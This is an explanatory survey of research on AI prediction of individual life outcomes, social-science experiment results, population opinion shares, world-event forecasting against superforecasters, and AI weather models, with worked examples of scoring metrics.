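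Life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation, a measure for yes-or-no predictions on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This was 11% better than the other methods tested, but still far from perfect. The model also did better for people with more recorded health events, so the result may not carry over to outcomes that leave fewer records.

Another objection is that the results may owe more to the data than to the model. When Savcisens and colleagues predicted people's answers to four questions about extraversion, life2vec scored higher than an older type of neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. They concluded that much of life2vec's versatility came from the dataset.

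### Who will have a child?

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested both the data and the methods. Teams used information up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a survey on topics including health, values, relationships and plans for children. The survey included 1,382 people whose outcomes were known. In the second phase, 12 teams worked with government registers that covered about six million people and recorded their incomes, jobs, homes, relatives, neighbours and colleagues.

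Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child in those three years, so a model that predicted no births would be 85% accurate. The organisers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did. Recall is the share the model identified among the people who had a child.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

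F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, which gives an F1 of 0.59. Out of 1,000 typical people, of whom 150 have a child, it would predict a child for about 175 and be right about 96 of them. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, which gives an F1 of 0.76.

| Source of the prediction | F1, survey | F1, registers |
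|---|---|---|
| Basic demographics (age, partner, existing children and so on) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| The person's stated plans for children | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Asking people about their plans was therefore more useful than having the government's records on the whole population. Only 38% of the survey models beat the prediction based on stated plans alone. Part of the survey's lead arose because a larger share of its respondents (22%) had a child, which makes a high F1 easier to get. Correcting for this lowered the best survey model's F1 to 0.63, but when the researchers compared the two best models on the same people, the register model still had larger errors. Adding people beyond about 100,000 did not help much.

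The winners in both phases used gradient-boosted decision trees, a well-established method that adds together many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. On the registers, a version of life2vec and an LLM fine-tuned on written-out life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner. The LLM was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and computing time was limited, so a 2026 frontier model might do better. But the top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, which suggests the records contained few clues about them.

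LLMs have done better elsewhere. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi et al., 2026) fine-tuned a larger LLM on the life histories of about 52,000 people in Germany to predict the next event in other people's lives. The model got the type of event right 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for gradient-boosted trees. It got both the type and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the trees. Some of these events are very easy to predict, though. The end of military service almost always follows the start, and the researchers had assigned retirement at 67 to anyone with no earlier retirement on record. The model also predicts only one future for each person, with no reliable estimate of how likely it is.

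### How much of the error is chance?

Sivak and colleagues could not rerun anyone's life, but they could simulate the part of it that biologists understand fairly well.

1. They created simulated people by copying the age, partnership status and plans of real survey respondents.
2. Simulated couples who want a child within three years try every month. Their chance of conceiving depends on age and on a level of fertility that the simulation assigns at random.
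3. Some pregnancies end in a loss, also at random, at rates that depend on age.
4. Nobody else has a child, except for some couples whose contraception fails.
5. The researchers trained a model to predict the simulated births from age, partnership status and plans. In the simulation, everything else is chance, so this model's F1 is the ceiling.

The ceiling depends on how many births come from contraceptive failure. If 1% do, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, and if contraceptive failure caused all of them, the ceiling would fall to 0.86 for the survey and 0.88 for the registers.

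The best survey model was 0.24 short of a perfect score. On these figures, chance in reproduction accounts for 0.06 to 0.14 of that gap, and missing information, imperfect methods and all other kinds of chance account for the rest. Reaching even the lowest ceiling would require raising recall from 66% to 83% without losing precision. Across all rounds of the survey phase, the teams raised recall by 8 percentage points.

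The real limit on prediction is probably lower than the simulated one. The simulated people never change their minds or separate, and those who want a child start trying at once. Real people lose jobs and meet new partners as the months pass, and the best register model's recall was indeed lower for later births, falling most steeply over the first few months. However, some of what is random in the simulation may have causes that better biology could identify. Predicting from those causes would require data on individual menstrual cycles and events inside cells, which nobody is likely to collect for a whole population.

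### Acting on weak forecasts

Doctors, landlords, banks and judges already predict how people's lives will go, and US public bodies use statistical tools to do so in child protection and criminal justice. The studies above do not show how accurate any particular tool is. Cantrell and colleagues note that agencies often have records on more people but less information about each, and that they often predict weeks or months ahead rather than six years, which should be easier. But the agencies' tools have to work on future cases, when the patterns may have changed, whereas the researchers trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years.

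Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model is accurate enough for its purpose and whether it beats a simple model or an expert.

A weak forecast can still be better than the expert judgement it would replace. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and others that using a machine-learning model instead of judges for bail decisions could cut the number of people detained before trial by 40%, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. The estimate does not come from a court using the model, but a model with a low R-squared could plausibly be this useful.

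Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss their trial, and that a tool splits the 1,000 into two halves, one with a 30% risk of missing it and the other with a 10% risk. The tool's R-squared is only about 0.06, close to the Challenge's worst results, yet people in the first half are three times as likely to miss their trial. Whether the tool is accurate enough depends on how the court uses it. Detaining the riskier half would prevent 150 missed trials but lock up 350 people who would have come anyway. If the court texted the riskier half a reminder instead, those 350 people would just get a message they didn't need.

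## Predicting how groups respond and how experiments come out

The court's tool cannot identify which of the 500 riskier defendants will miss their trial, but its estimate of about 150 absences should be roughly right. Forecasts about groups only need a total or an average, so much of what makes individuals hard to predict no longer matters.

### Why averages are easier

Suppose again that people rate how much they like jazz from 0 to 100. The average is 50, and individual answers typically fall about 25 points above or below it. A forecaster who knows only the average will predict 50 for everybody and typically miss by about 25 points. But if the task is to predict the average answer of a randomly chosen group, Ana's 70 will tend to be offset by someone else's 30:

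typical miss = 25 ÷ √(number of people)

A forecast of the share of people who like jazz is typically off by 5 percentage points for a group of 25, 2.5 points for 100 and 0.25 points for 10,000, even though the forecaster doesn't know which of them like it.

People's deviations from the average cancel out only under two conditions. First, the forecaster has to know the population's average. If they think it is 56 when it is 50, their forecast will be 6 points too high however large the group is. Second, the deviations have to be largely independent. If everyone has just read the same glowing review of a jazz album, their answers will all move in the same direction.

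Experiments can also cancel some of the forecaster's own error, because a treatment effect is the difference between two groups' averages, such as those of people who have heard a talk about jazz and people who have not. If a model's predictions are 6 points too high for both groups, subtracting one average from the other removes that error and leaves only errors that differ between the groups. A model can therefore correctly predict how much a message changes people's opinions even if it is wrong about what those opinions are.

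### Simulating an experiment

In July 2026, the Harvard psychology researcher Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published a large test of this idea in *Nature*. They used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to predict 469 treatment effects from 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, recording their plans before seeing the results.

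1. They gave the model a description of a hypothetical American, the text that participants in one condition of the experiment had read, and the question that followed.
2. The model estimated how that person would answer.
3. They repeated this for a representative range of people in every condition.
4. They averaged the simulated answers in each condition.
5. They subtracted one condition's average from another's, which gave a predicted treatment effect.
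6. They compared the predicted effects with the ones the experiments had found.

The predicted and real effects were strongly correlated, at 0.85 in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which used a slightly different set of effects. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a position paper, mistakenly reports that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in effects after adjusting for measurement error. The adjusted correlation was 0.91, so the share of the variation was about 83% (0.91²), or 72% (0.85²) without the adjustment. Even these figures assume that someone has first corrected the predicted effect sizes.

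The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended. The model was therefore not just reproducing results from its training data, which might have included some of the other experiments. But the unpublished studies were the same kind of experiment as the others, in which Americans read something and answered questions about it.

The model was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, and combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had found something similar for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.87 for 119 experts, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, which was released only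 months before GPT-4.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that the interventions in a megastudy usually all target the same outcome, so their effects can be similar in size and hard to rank.

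### The right order and the wrong sizes

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology's economics school, points out in a commentary on the study. This is compatible with a high correlation. Imagine four messages that encourage people to get vaccinated:

| Message | Real effect (percentage points) | Predicted effect |
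|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The predictions rank the messages correctly, and their correlation with the real effects is 1. But their R-squared is −1.6, so predicting the average effect of 2 points for all four messages would have given much smaller errors.

A health agency that only wants to know which message to use can rely on the predicted ranking. But suppose it needs another 60,000 people to get vaccinated and can reach a million. On the predicted figures, message A will persuade 80,000 of them, so the agency plans nothing further, but the message persuades only 40,000. The number who get vaccinated could easily be lower still, because these experiments mostly measure what people say they intend to do. Control, meaning reliably reaching a chosen outcome, requires predicting the size of each message's effect as well as the ranking, unless the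 agency can count vaccinations during the campaign and expand it if they fall short.

The agency could also halve the model's predictions, since in past experiments they were typically twice as large as they should have been, but the right correction for a new subject could be different.

Someone who wants to do harm may only need a model to rank messages by their likely effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set.

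### Predicting how much people disagree

In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had 45 LLMs predict what share of a population would choose each answer to a question. A politician or a company would want to know these shares because an average can hide disagreement. An average rating of 50 for jazz, for example, could mean that everybody is indifferent to it or that half love it and half hate it. The study combined 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, on topics including political opinions, gambles and jokes.

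One question is about a train that will kill five people unless you divert it to a track where it will kill two. Suppose that 80% of people would divert it and 20% would do nothing. A forecaster with no idea would predict 50% for each, which is 30 percentage points out. If a model predicts 62% and 38%, it is 18 points out, and its score is:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ even split's distance) = 100 × (1 − 18 ÷ 30) = 40

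(The researchers actually divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

A perfect prediction scores 100 and predicting an even split scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its predictions were typically closer to an even split than to the truth. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. The newest models tested date from early 2025.

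Larger models did better, and each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, added roughly the same number of points to the score. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb.

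Across eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but at only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. With so few models this is rough evidence, but it suggests that an AI could become much better at mathematics without becoming much better at predicting people.

The models were best at predicting stated opinions and worse at predicting choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. On questions about conspiracy theories, manipulativeness and which jokes are funny, even the best models often did worse than a guess that answers would be evenly split. The models were also less accurate for particular groups than for whole populations. Scores fell by an average of 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5 points for those defined by political affiliation and 9.9 points for those defined by how religious people were. These drops are probably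 larger than usual, because the researchers had picked questions on which groups differed most.

Some of the difficulty comes from how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The first stage of training penalises a model for giving a low probability to something people do write, so it learns to spread its predictions over the whole range of views. Later training, often called alignment training, rewards it for answers that people approve of, which encourages it to concentrate on a single good answer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after alignment training. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased, and on the most divisive questions the training made the predictions worse.

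Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, which helps with any task. The researchers estimate that this and other direct benefits added 6.5 points, while the loss of variety subtracted 1.7. A model that kept the benefits without losing variety would be a better simulator than either version.

Another way to improve a simulator is to train it on how people answered in past experiments. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers by 400,491 people in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, on these answers. In studies it had not trained on, its predictions were closer to the spread of human answers than the original model's, by 26% in one version of the paper and 36% in another. In the version with the lower figure, it also beat GPT-4o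 by 13%. The improvement over the original model was 71% when the fine-tuned model had trained on some conditions of a study and had to predict the others. So it is much easier to predict a new variation on an experiment than a new experiment. Chiron, the model trained on human behaviour, also had its largest advantage in familiar areas.

### Effects that appear only in the simulation

Too little variety in simulated answers can also make an experiment appear to work when it does not. In an experiment with two groups of 200 people whose ratings typically vary by 25 points, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2.5 points between the groups' averages, so researchers wouldn't take a 1-point gap seriously. If simulated people's ratings vary by only 5 points, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.5 points. A 1-point gap is twice that size, which is roughly the threshold for statistical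 significance. Simulating 20,000 people instead of 400 makes it even easier for a trivial gap to reach significance.

This may partly explain what Cui and others found when they had LLMs repeat 156 published experiments. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), the LLMs reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. But they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where humans had shown none.

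Suppose that 20 out of 100 messages work, and that one model has both of those rates. It would flag 16 of the 20 that work and 66 of the 80 that do not. About 20% of the 82 flagged messages would work, which is no better than picking at random. This is a bad case, since the two rates may come from different models. The predicted effect sizes are more useful than the verdicts, because they correlated at roughly 0.5 with the effect sizes measured in humans.

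The simulations did worse at predicting interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, for example when a message works on young people but not on old ones. *The AI interviewer*, which summarises a version of Cui's study with 154 experiments, gives success rates of 76% for main effects and 47% for interactions. Choosing the message that will work best on each person requires predicting interactions.

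Field experiments, which test interventions in everyday life, give some evidence about other countries. In one test, GPT-4 chose the correct outcome for about 78% of field experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it did worse on studies about gender and studies in non-Western settings. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 was broadly accurate across American demographic groups, but somewhat more accurate for white people and Republicans.

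A simulation can also match the human data closely and still get the effects of an intervention wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) attributes part of this error to the link between attitudes and behaviour, which is weak in people but too strong in LLMs' answers. For example, a film about plastic in the oceans might make viewers more worried but hardly change what they buy. If worry and shopping habits are too closely linked in the simulation, the film will seem to change both. When the researchers loosened the link, the estimated effects on attitudes improved, but those on behaviour did not. They conclude that the models do not represent how a particular intervention changes what people do.

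A related problem is that people can do the same thing for different reasons, as *What People Almost Did* (2026) argues. One person may stay at home on election day because she distrusts every candidate, and another because he can't get to the polling station. A simulation that keeps both at home fits the data perfectly, but if it represents their reasons incorrectly, it will wrongly predict how a free bus to the polling station would affect whether they vote.

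### Checking simulated participants against real ones

One common approach is to test a model on questions that people have already answered and, if it does well, trust it on similar ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is enough for exploring ideas but cannot rule out a systematic error on the new question. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) likewise recommends using simulated samples to screen hypotheses and human data to estimate effect sizes. Prolific, a survey platform that makes its money from human respondents and so has an interest in the answer, reached much the same conclusion after trying to reproduce a survey of 996 Americans, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

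Hullman and colleagues instead favour statistical calibration, which uses a smaller number of real people to correct the simulation. Suppose 10,000 simulated people show 46% support for a new tax. The researchers also survey 500 real people and have the model predict those same people's answers. The model predicts 47% support, but only 40% are in favour, so it is 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 from 46 gives a corrected estimate of 39%. If the 500 are a random sample of the population, this correction removes the model's bias, however large it is.

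Simulated people add more precision when the model is better at predicting how real people's answers differ. In Ahn and colleagues' tests, the LLM accounted for about 5% of the variation around the average answers. At that level, even an unlimited number of simulated people would make a survey of 500 real people only about as precise as a survey of 526 (500 ÷ 0.95). *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several versions of this correction improve precision, and provides software that helps researchers decide how much of a budget to spend on people and how much on predictions.

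### Simulated societies

The simulated people discussed so far answered separately, but real people also talk, copy and argue, so their deviations don't cancel in the same way. Some researchers therefore put many LLM agents in a shared world and let them interact. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes simulated towns where agents gossip and form relationships, and platforms that simulate millions of social media users.

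Predicting each person's choices correctly is not enough to predict how a group will respond. *Bias Cascade* (2026) proves this with an example of two people who each choose 0 or 1. When neither can see the other's choice, they make the same choice half the time. Then the first person's choice is made public. In reality the second person copies it, so the two always match, but in the simulation the second person does the opposite, so they never match. Each person still picks 1 exactly half the time in both cases, so a test of individual predictions would find no error. Yet publishing the choice raises agreement by 50 percentage points in reality and lowers it by 50 in the simulation. Someone simulating a bank run or a boycott often wants to find out whether people will follow the crowd or react against it.

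Li and Tao point out that the same population can behave very differently under a different voting rule or recommendation algorithm. For example, a platform might fight a false rumour by showing it to fewer users. A simulation in which agents simply send each other messages cannot represent this, except perhaps as an extra line in the agents' instructions.

Li and Tao describe two main ways of checking a simulated society. The first is to judge whether it looks human, often from a few selected transcripts and with little information about how much the outcome varies between runs. The second is to test whether it reproduces recorded events, such as how far a piece of news spread or how opinion shifted over time. The second gives better evidence, but the model's training data may have included accounts of the events, and researchers can adjust the simulation until it fits. Neither check shows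 that a simulation of thousands or millions of agents can predict a collective event. To show that, researchers would have to record the results of many runs before the event and then compare them with a baseline, such as opinion polls or the assumption that nothing will change.

LLMs have passed tests of this kind for people who answer separately. GPT-4 anticipated the overall pattern of 600 people's answers to personality questions before any of them had responded, according to TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses*. Those people didn't need to guess what the others would do, whereas a depositor deciding whether to join a bank run has to think mainly about what other depositors will do.

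## Forecasting world events

Each war or bank run happens only once, and a few people's decisions can determine its outcome, so individual quirks do not cancel out as they do in a survey. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected economic and political predictions from specialists and found them barely better than random guesses. Tetlock later identified a small group of skilled forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. They have a long record of unusually accurate forecasts and are now the usual standard for judging AI.

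### How an AI forecasting system works

A forecasting question needs a deadline and exact wording, so that everyone can agree afterwards on the answer. In early 2026, for example, a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus included the question of whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock market listing before 15 March. Leading systems, such as the one from the company Cassi AI that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, go through roughly these steps:

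1. An LLM breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how long companies usually take to prepare a listing, and turns them into search queries.
2. The system searches news and other sources, and discards whatever is out of date or irrelevant.
3. It estimates the probability several times, often with different models. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots has the model first write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly.
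4. It combines the estimates, for example by taking the median or by having another LLM weigh up the reasoning.
5. Some systems then correct the result using their past record. If events they rated at 80% have happened 90% of the time, they raise new forecasts of 80%. Some also cap their forecasts, so that one misread news story cannot make them almost certain.

AI's main advantage over human forecasters is the amount of research it can do. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an LLM can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's analyses, estimates that a good set of steps around the model also improves forecasting by about as much as nine months of progress in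 the underlying models.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better.

Suppose there are ten elections, each with two candidates and a clear favourite. A cautious forecaster gives every favourite a 70% chance of winning, a confident one gives every favourite 99%, and a third gives every favourite 50%. If eight favourites win, the cautious forecaster's squared error is 0.09 (0.3²) for each of those eight elections and 0.49 (0.7²) for each of the other two. The average is 0.17.

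| Forecast for every favourite | Brier score if 8 of 10 win | Brier score if all 10 win |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.196 | 0.0001 |

Confident forecasts score better than cautious ones only if they are right often enough. If eight of ten favourites win, the best probability to give every favourite is 80%, which is also the calibrated one. Forecasts are calibrated when events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

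A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The correction in step 5 improves calibration without making the system any better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. In Metaculus's tests, it lowered bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

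### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main public comparison between AI and superforecasters. Half its questions, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date, come from databases. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 36 cents, the price implies that the event has roughly a 36% chance of happening.

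The benchmark converts Brier scores, after adjusting for how hard the questions were, to an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Harford gives these scores for autumn 2026.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench index |
|---|---|
| Infallible oracle | 100 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| LLMs with no special tuning | just over 61 |
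| Always saying 50% | 50 |

The institute had announced in July that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, the first time an AI had done so. On an early ranking that used only the database questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters, but those questions suit LLMs because doing well on them mostly depends on looking up a lot of data.

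The comparison is weakened by timing, because the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although trials have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The institute uses the median of the superforecasters' predictions, which provides some of the benefit of a team but not what people learn from arguing with one another.

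Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of the old baseline, since ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the bots answer the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots as a team scored 20.03 points per question below the Pros. In spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer season, which could easily be chance. Pooling forecasts worked only when the team's members were good, since a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the Pros.

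In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the individual rankings, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Individual rankings depend more on luck than team scores do, but here both show the same pattern.

AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. On 20 August, with the contest still under way, an AI system was in first place and others held four more of the top ten places. In the spring, a fairly simple bot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search, ranked 33rd out of 1,130. That rank overstates its performance, because many people answer only a few questions. The bot was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of them.

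The best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but no test clearly shows that AI has passed them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes slightly further, saying AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. The difference is small enough that the next round of superforecasts on ForecastBench could settle it either way.

### Leaked answers, market prices and easy questions

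Earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters mostly came from backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. The answer may be in the model's training data or on a web page updated after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to ignore the outcome still had very different Brier scores from models that had no information about it. It also describes a system that seemed to beat a human crowd on 177 past questions but did not do so on another set. To avoid leaked answers, *ForecastBench* (2024) uses only questions that nobody can answer yet, and the Metaculus tournaments also use questions about future events.

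A live test can still give forecasters a lot of help. On ForecastBench's market questions, they see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, calculates what someone would score by copying that price.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own LLM runs, without the price | 51.5 |
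| ForecastBench's own LLM runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the plain LLMs were hardly more accurate than someone who always says 50%, largely because they couldn't look up current news. With the price, their forecasts were still less accurate than the price itself. Superforecasters and Cassi's system evidently added information beyond the price.

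Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. This was a harder test because that price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had seen. The market did significantly better than 442 of the sets. With so many tests, a few sets would beat the market by luck, and after a correction for this, none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled out those two before the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them without the correction, and both then beat the market. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 on 57 questions, compared with the market's 0.100.

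Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Almost everyone gets questions like these right, so scores on them are a poor measure of who forecasts better.

In other comparisons, AI has matched the collective judgement of markets and economists without beating it. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times backtest on the US central bank's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market. By its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared live forecasts of economic statistics by 2025 LLMs with the consensus of forecasters surveyed by Bloomberg. On a scale where 0 means as good as the consensus and lower is worse, the best model's forecasts from the day before publication scored −0.007 and GPT-5's −0.017. Reading everything public is apparently enough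 for an AI to match a well-informed crowd.

### Longer forecasts and rare events

The Metaculus questions resolve within months, but company accounts give some idea of what happens over longer periods. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) found that the best LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, had an R-squared of 32.5% when forecasting one reporting period ahead but only 7.8% at 20 periods. Forma, a model trained for the task, fell from 38.0% to 23.7%. The future therefore becomes harder to predict, but at 20 periods a better model could still predict about two-thirds of the variation that the LLM no longer could.

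Accuracy does not always fall as the forecast horizon lengthens. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) found that two specially trained models scored lower on long horizons than on short ones, but the general-purpose model GLM-5.3 scored 57.4 on long horizons and 48.9 on short ones. Task difficulty affected scores more than horizon length did. On hard tasks, the three models scored between 27.4 and 37.1.

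Today's AI systems have not existed long enough to have a record of live forecasts of world events several years ahead. Superforecasters may not be the right standard at that range. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and subject experts predict events related to risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

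Rare events cause a different problem, because predicting them well barely improves an average score. Suppose that two out of 100 countries have a coup next year. A forecaster who gives every country a 0% chance gets a Brier score of 0.02, or 86 on the index before any adjustment for difficulty, despite foreseeing neither coup. A much better forecaster picks out ten countries, including the right two, and gives each of them a 20% chance and the rest 0%. Those warnings would be valuable to an embassy, but eight of the ten are false alarms, and the Brier score only improves to 0.016.

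Some of the largest surprises have been in AI itself. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one. One miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which looks more like a systematic error. Methods that start from how often something has happened before are likely to fail when the rate is changing quickly.

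### A small edge is not foreknowledge

Harford points out that someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all then happened. This is much better than guessing, but closer to guessing than to perfect prediction. Lack of skill doesn't explain the whole gap between 68.9 and a perfect 100. The best possible score on fair coin tosses would be 50, and nobody knows how much of the uncertainty about elections and wars more information could remove. The superforecasters' score is not the highest possible, and AI may well exceed it.

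Even a small forecasting edge can be worth a lot to someone who can use it thousands of times, as a casino does. This should make trading a good test of forecasting, although sound evidence from trading with real money is scarce and profit depends on more than accuracy. If a contract with a 62% chance of paying $1 costs 60 cents, the expected gain is 2 cents, which a 2-cent fee would wipe out. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed past trading on the exchange Kalshi and found that trading without regard to such costs could lose money, although its LLM trader used a very small model. In another replay, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecasts the same and changed only which bets to make and how much to stake, which made a substantial difference to the results. Replays cannot show how other traders would have reacted.

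To control events, an AI would need to answer conditional questions, such as how likely a government is to fall if fuel prices double. These contests mostly leave out such questions, and a forecast that the government has a 30% chance of falling doesn't identify what would bring it down. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters.

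Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who acts on it. A government might be likely to fall if fuel prices double, but only because a war would cause both. Raising fuel prices on purpose would then not have the same effect. Checking a causal forecast directly would require running history twice with one thing changed. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

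## Predicting the physical world

Weather is the large physical system where AI has most clearly overtaken conventional methods of prediction. Weather forecasters find out every few hours whether they were right and have detailed records going back decades, whereas nobody can rerun a war to check a forecast.

### How an AI weather model works

A conventional weather forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, called an analysis, which combines observations with an earlier short forecast. A supercomputer then uses the equations of physics to calculate how that state will change. An AI model replaces the equations with a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which Google runs operationally.

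1. The model takes two analyses, six hours apart, and the latest hourly satellite images.
2. It predicts temperature, wind, humidity, rain and other variables around the world for the next six hours. For weather at the surface, the grid points are about 11 km apart.
3. It feeds most of these predictions back in as its new starting point and predicts the following six hours. Sixty rounds make a 15-day forecast.
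4. It repeats the whole process with different random noise to produce 64 forecasts, known as an ensemble. If 16 of them have rain in Paris on Friday, the chance of rain is 25%.

Forecasters usually score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score. For each possible temperature, they take the share of the 64 forecasts that fall below it as the probability that the actual temperature will be below it, and calculate a Brier score for that probability. They then add up these scores across all possible temperatures.

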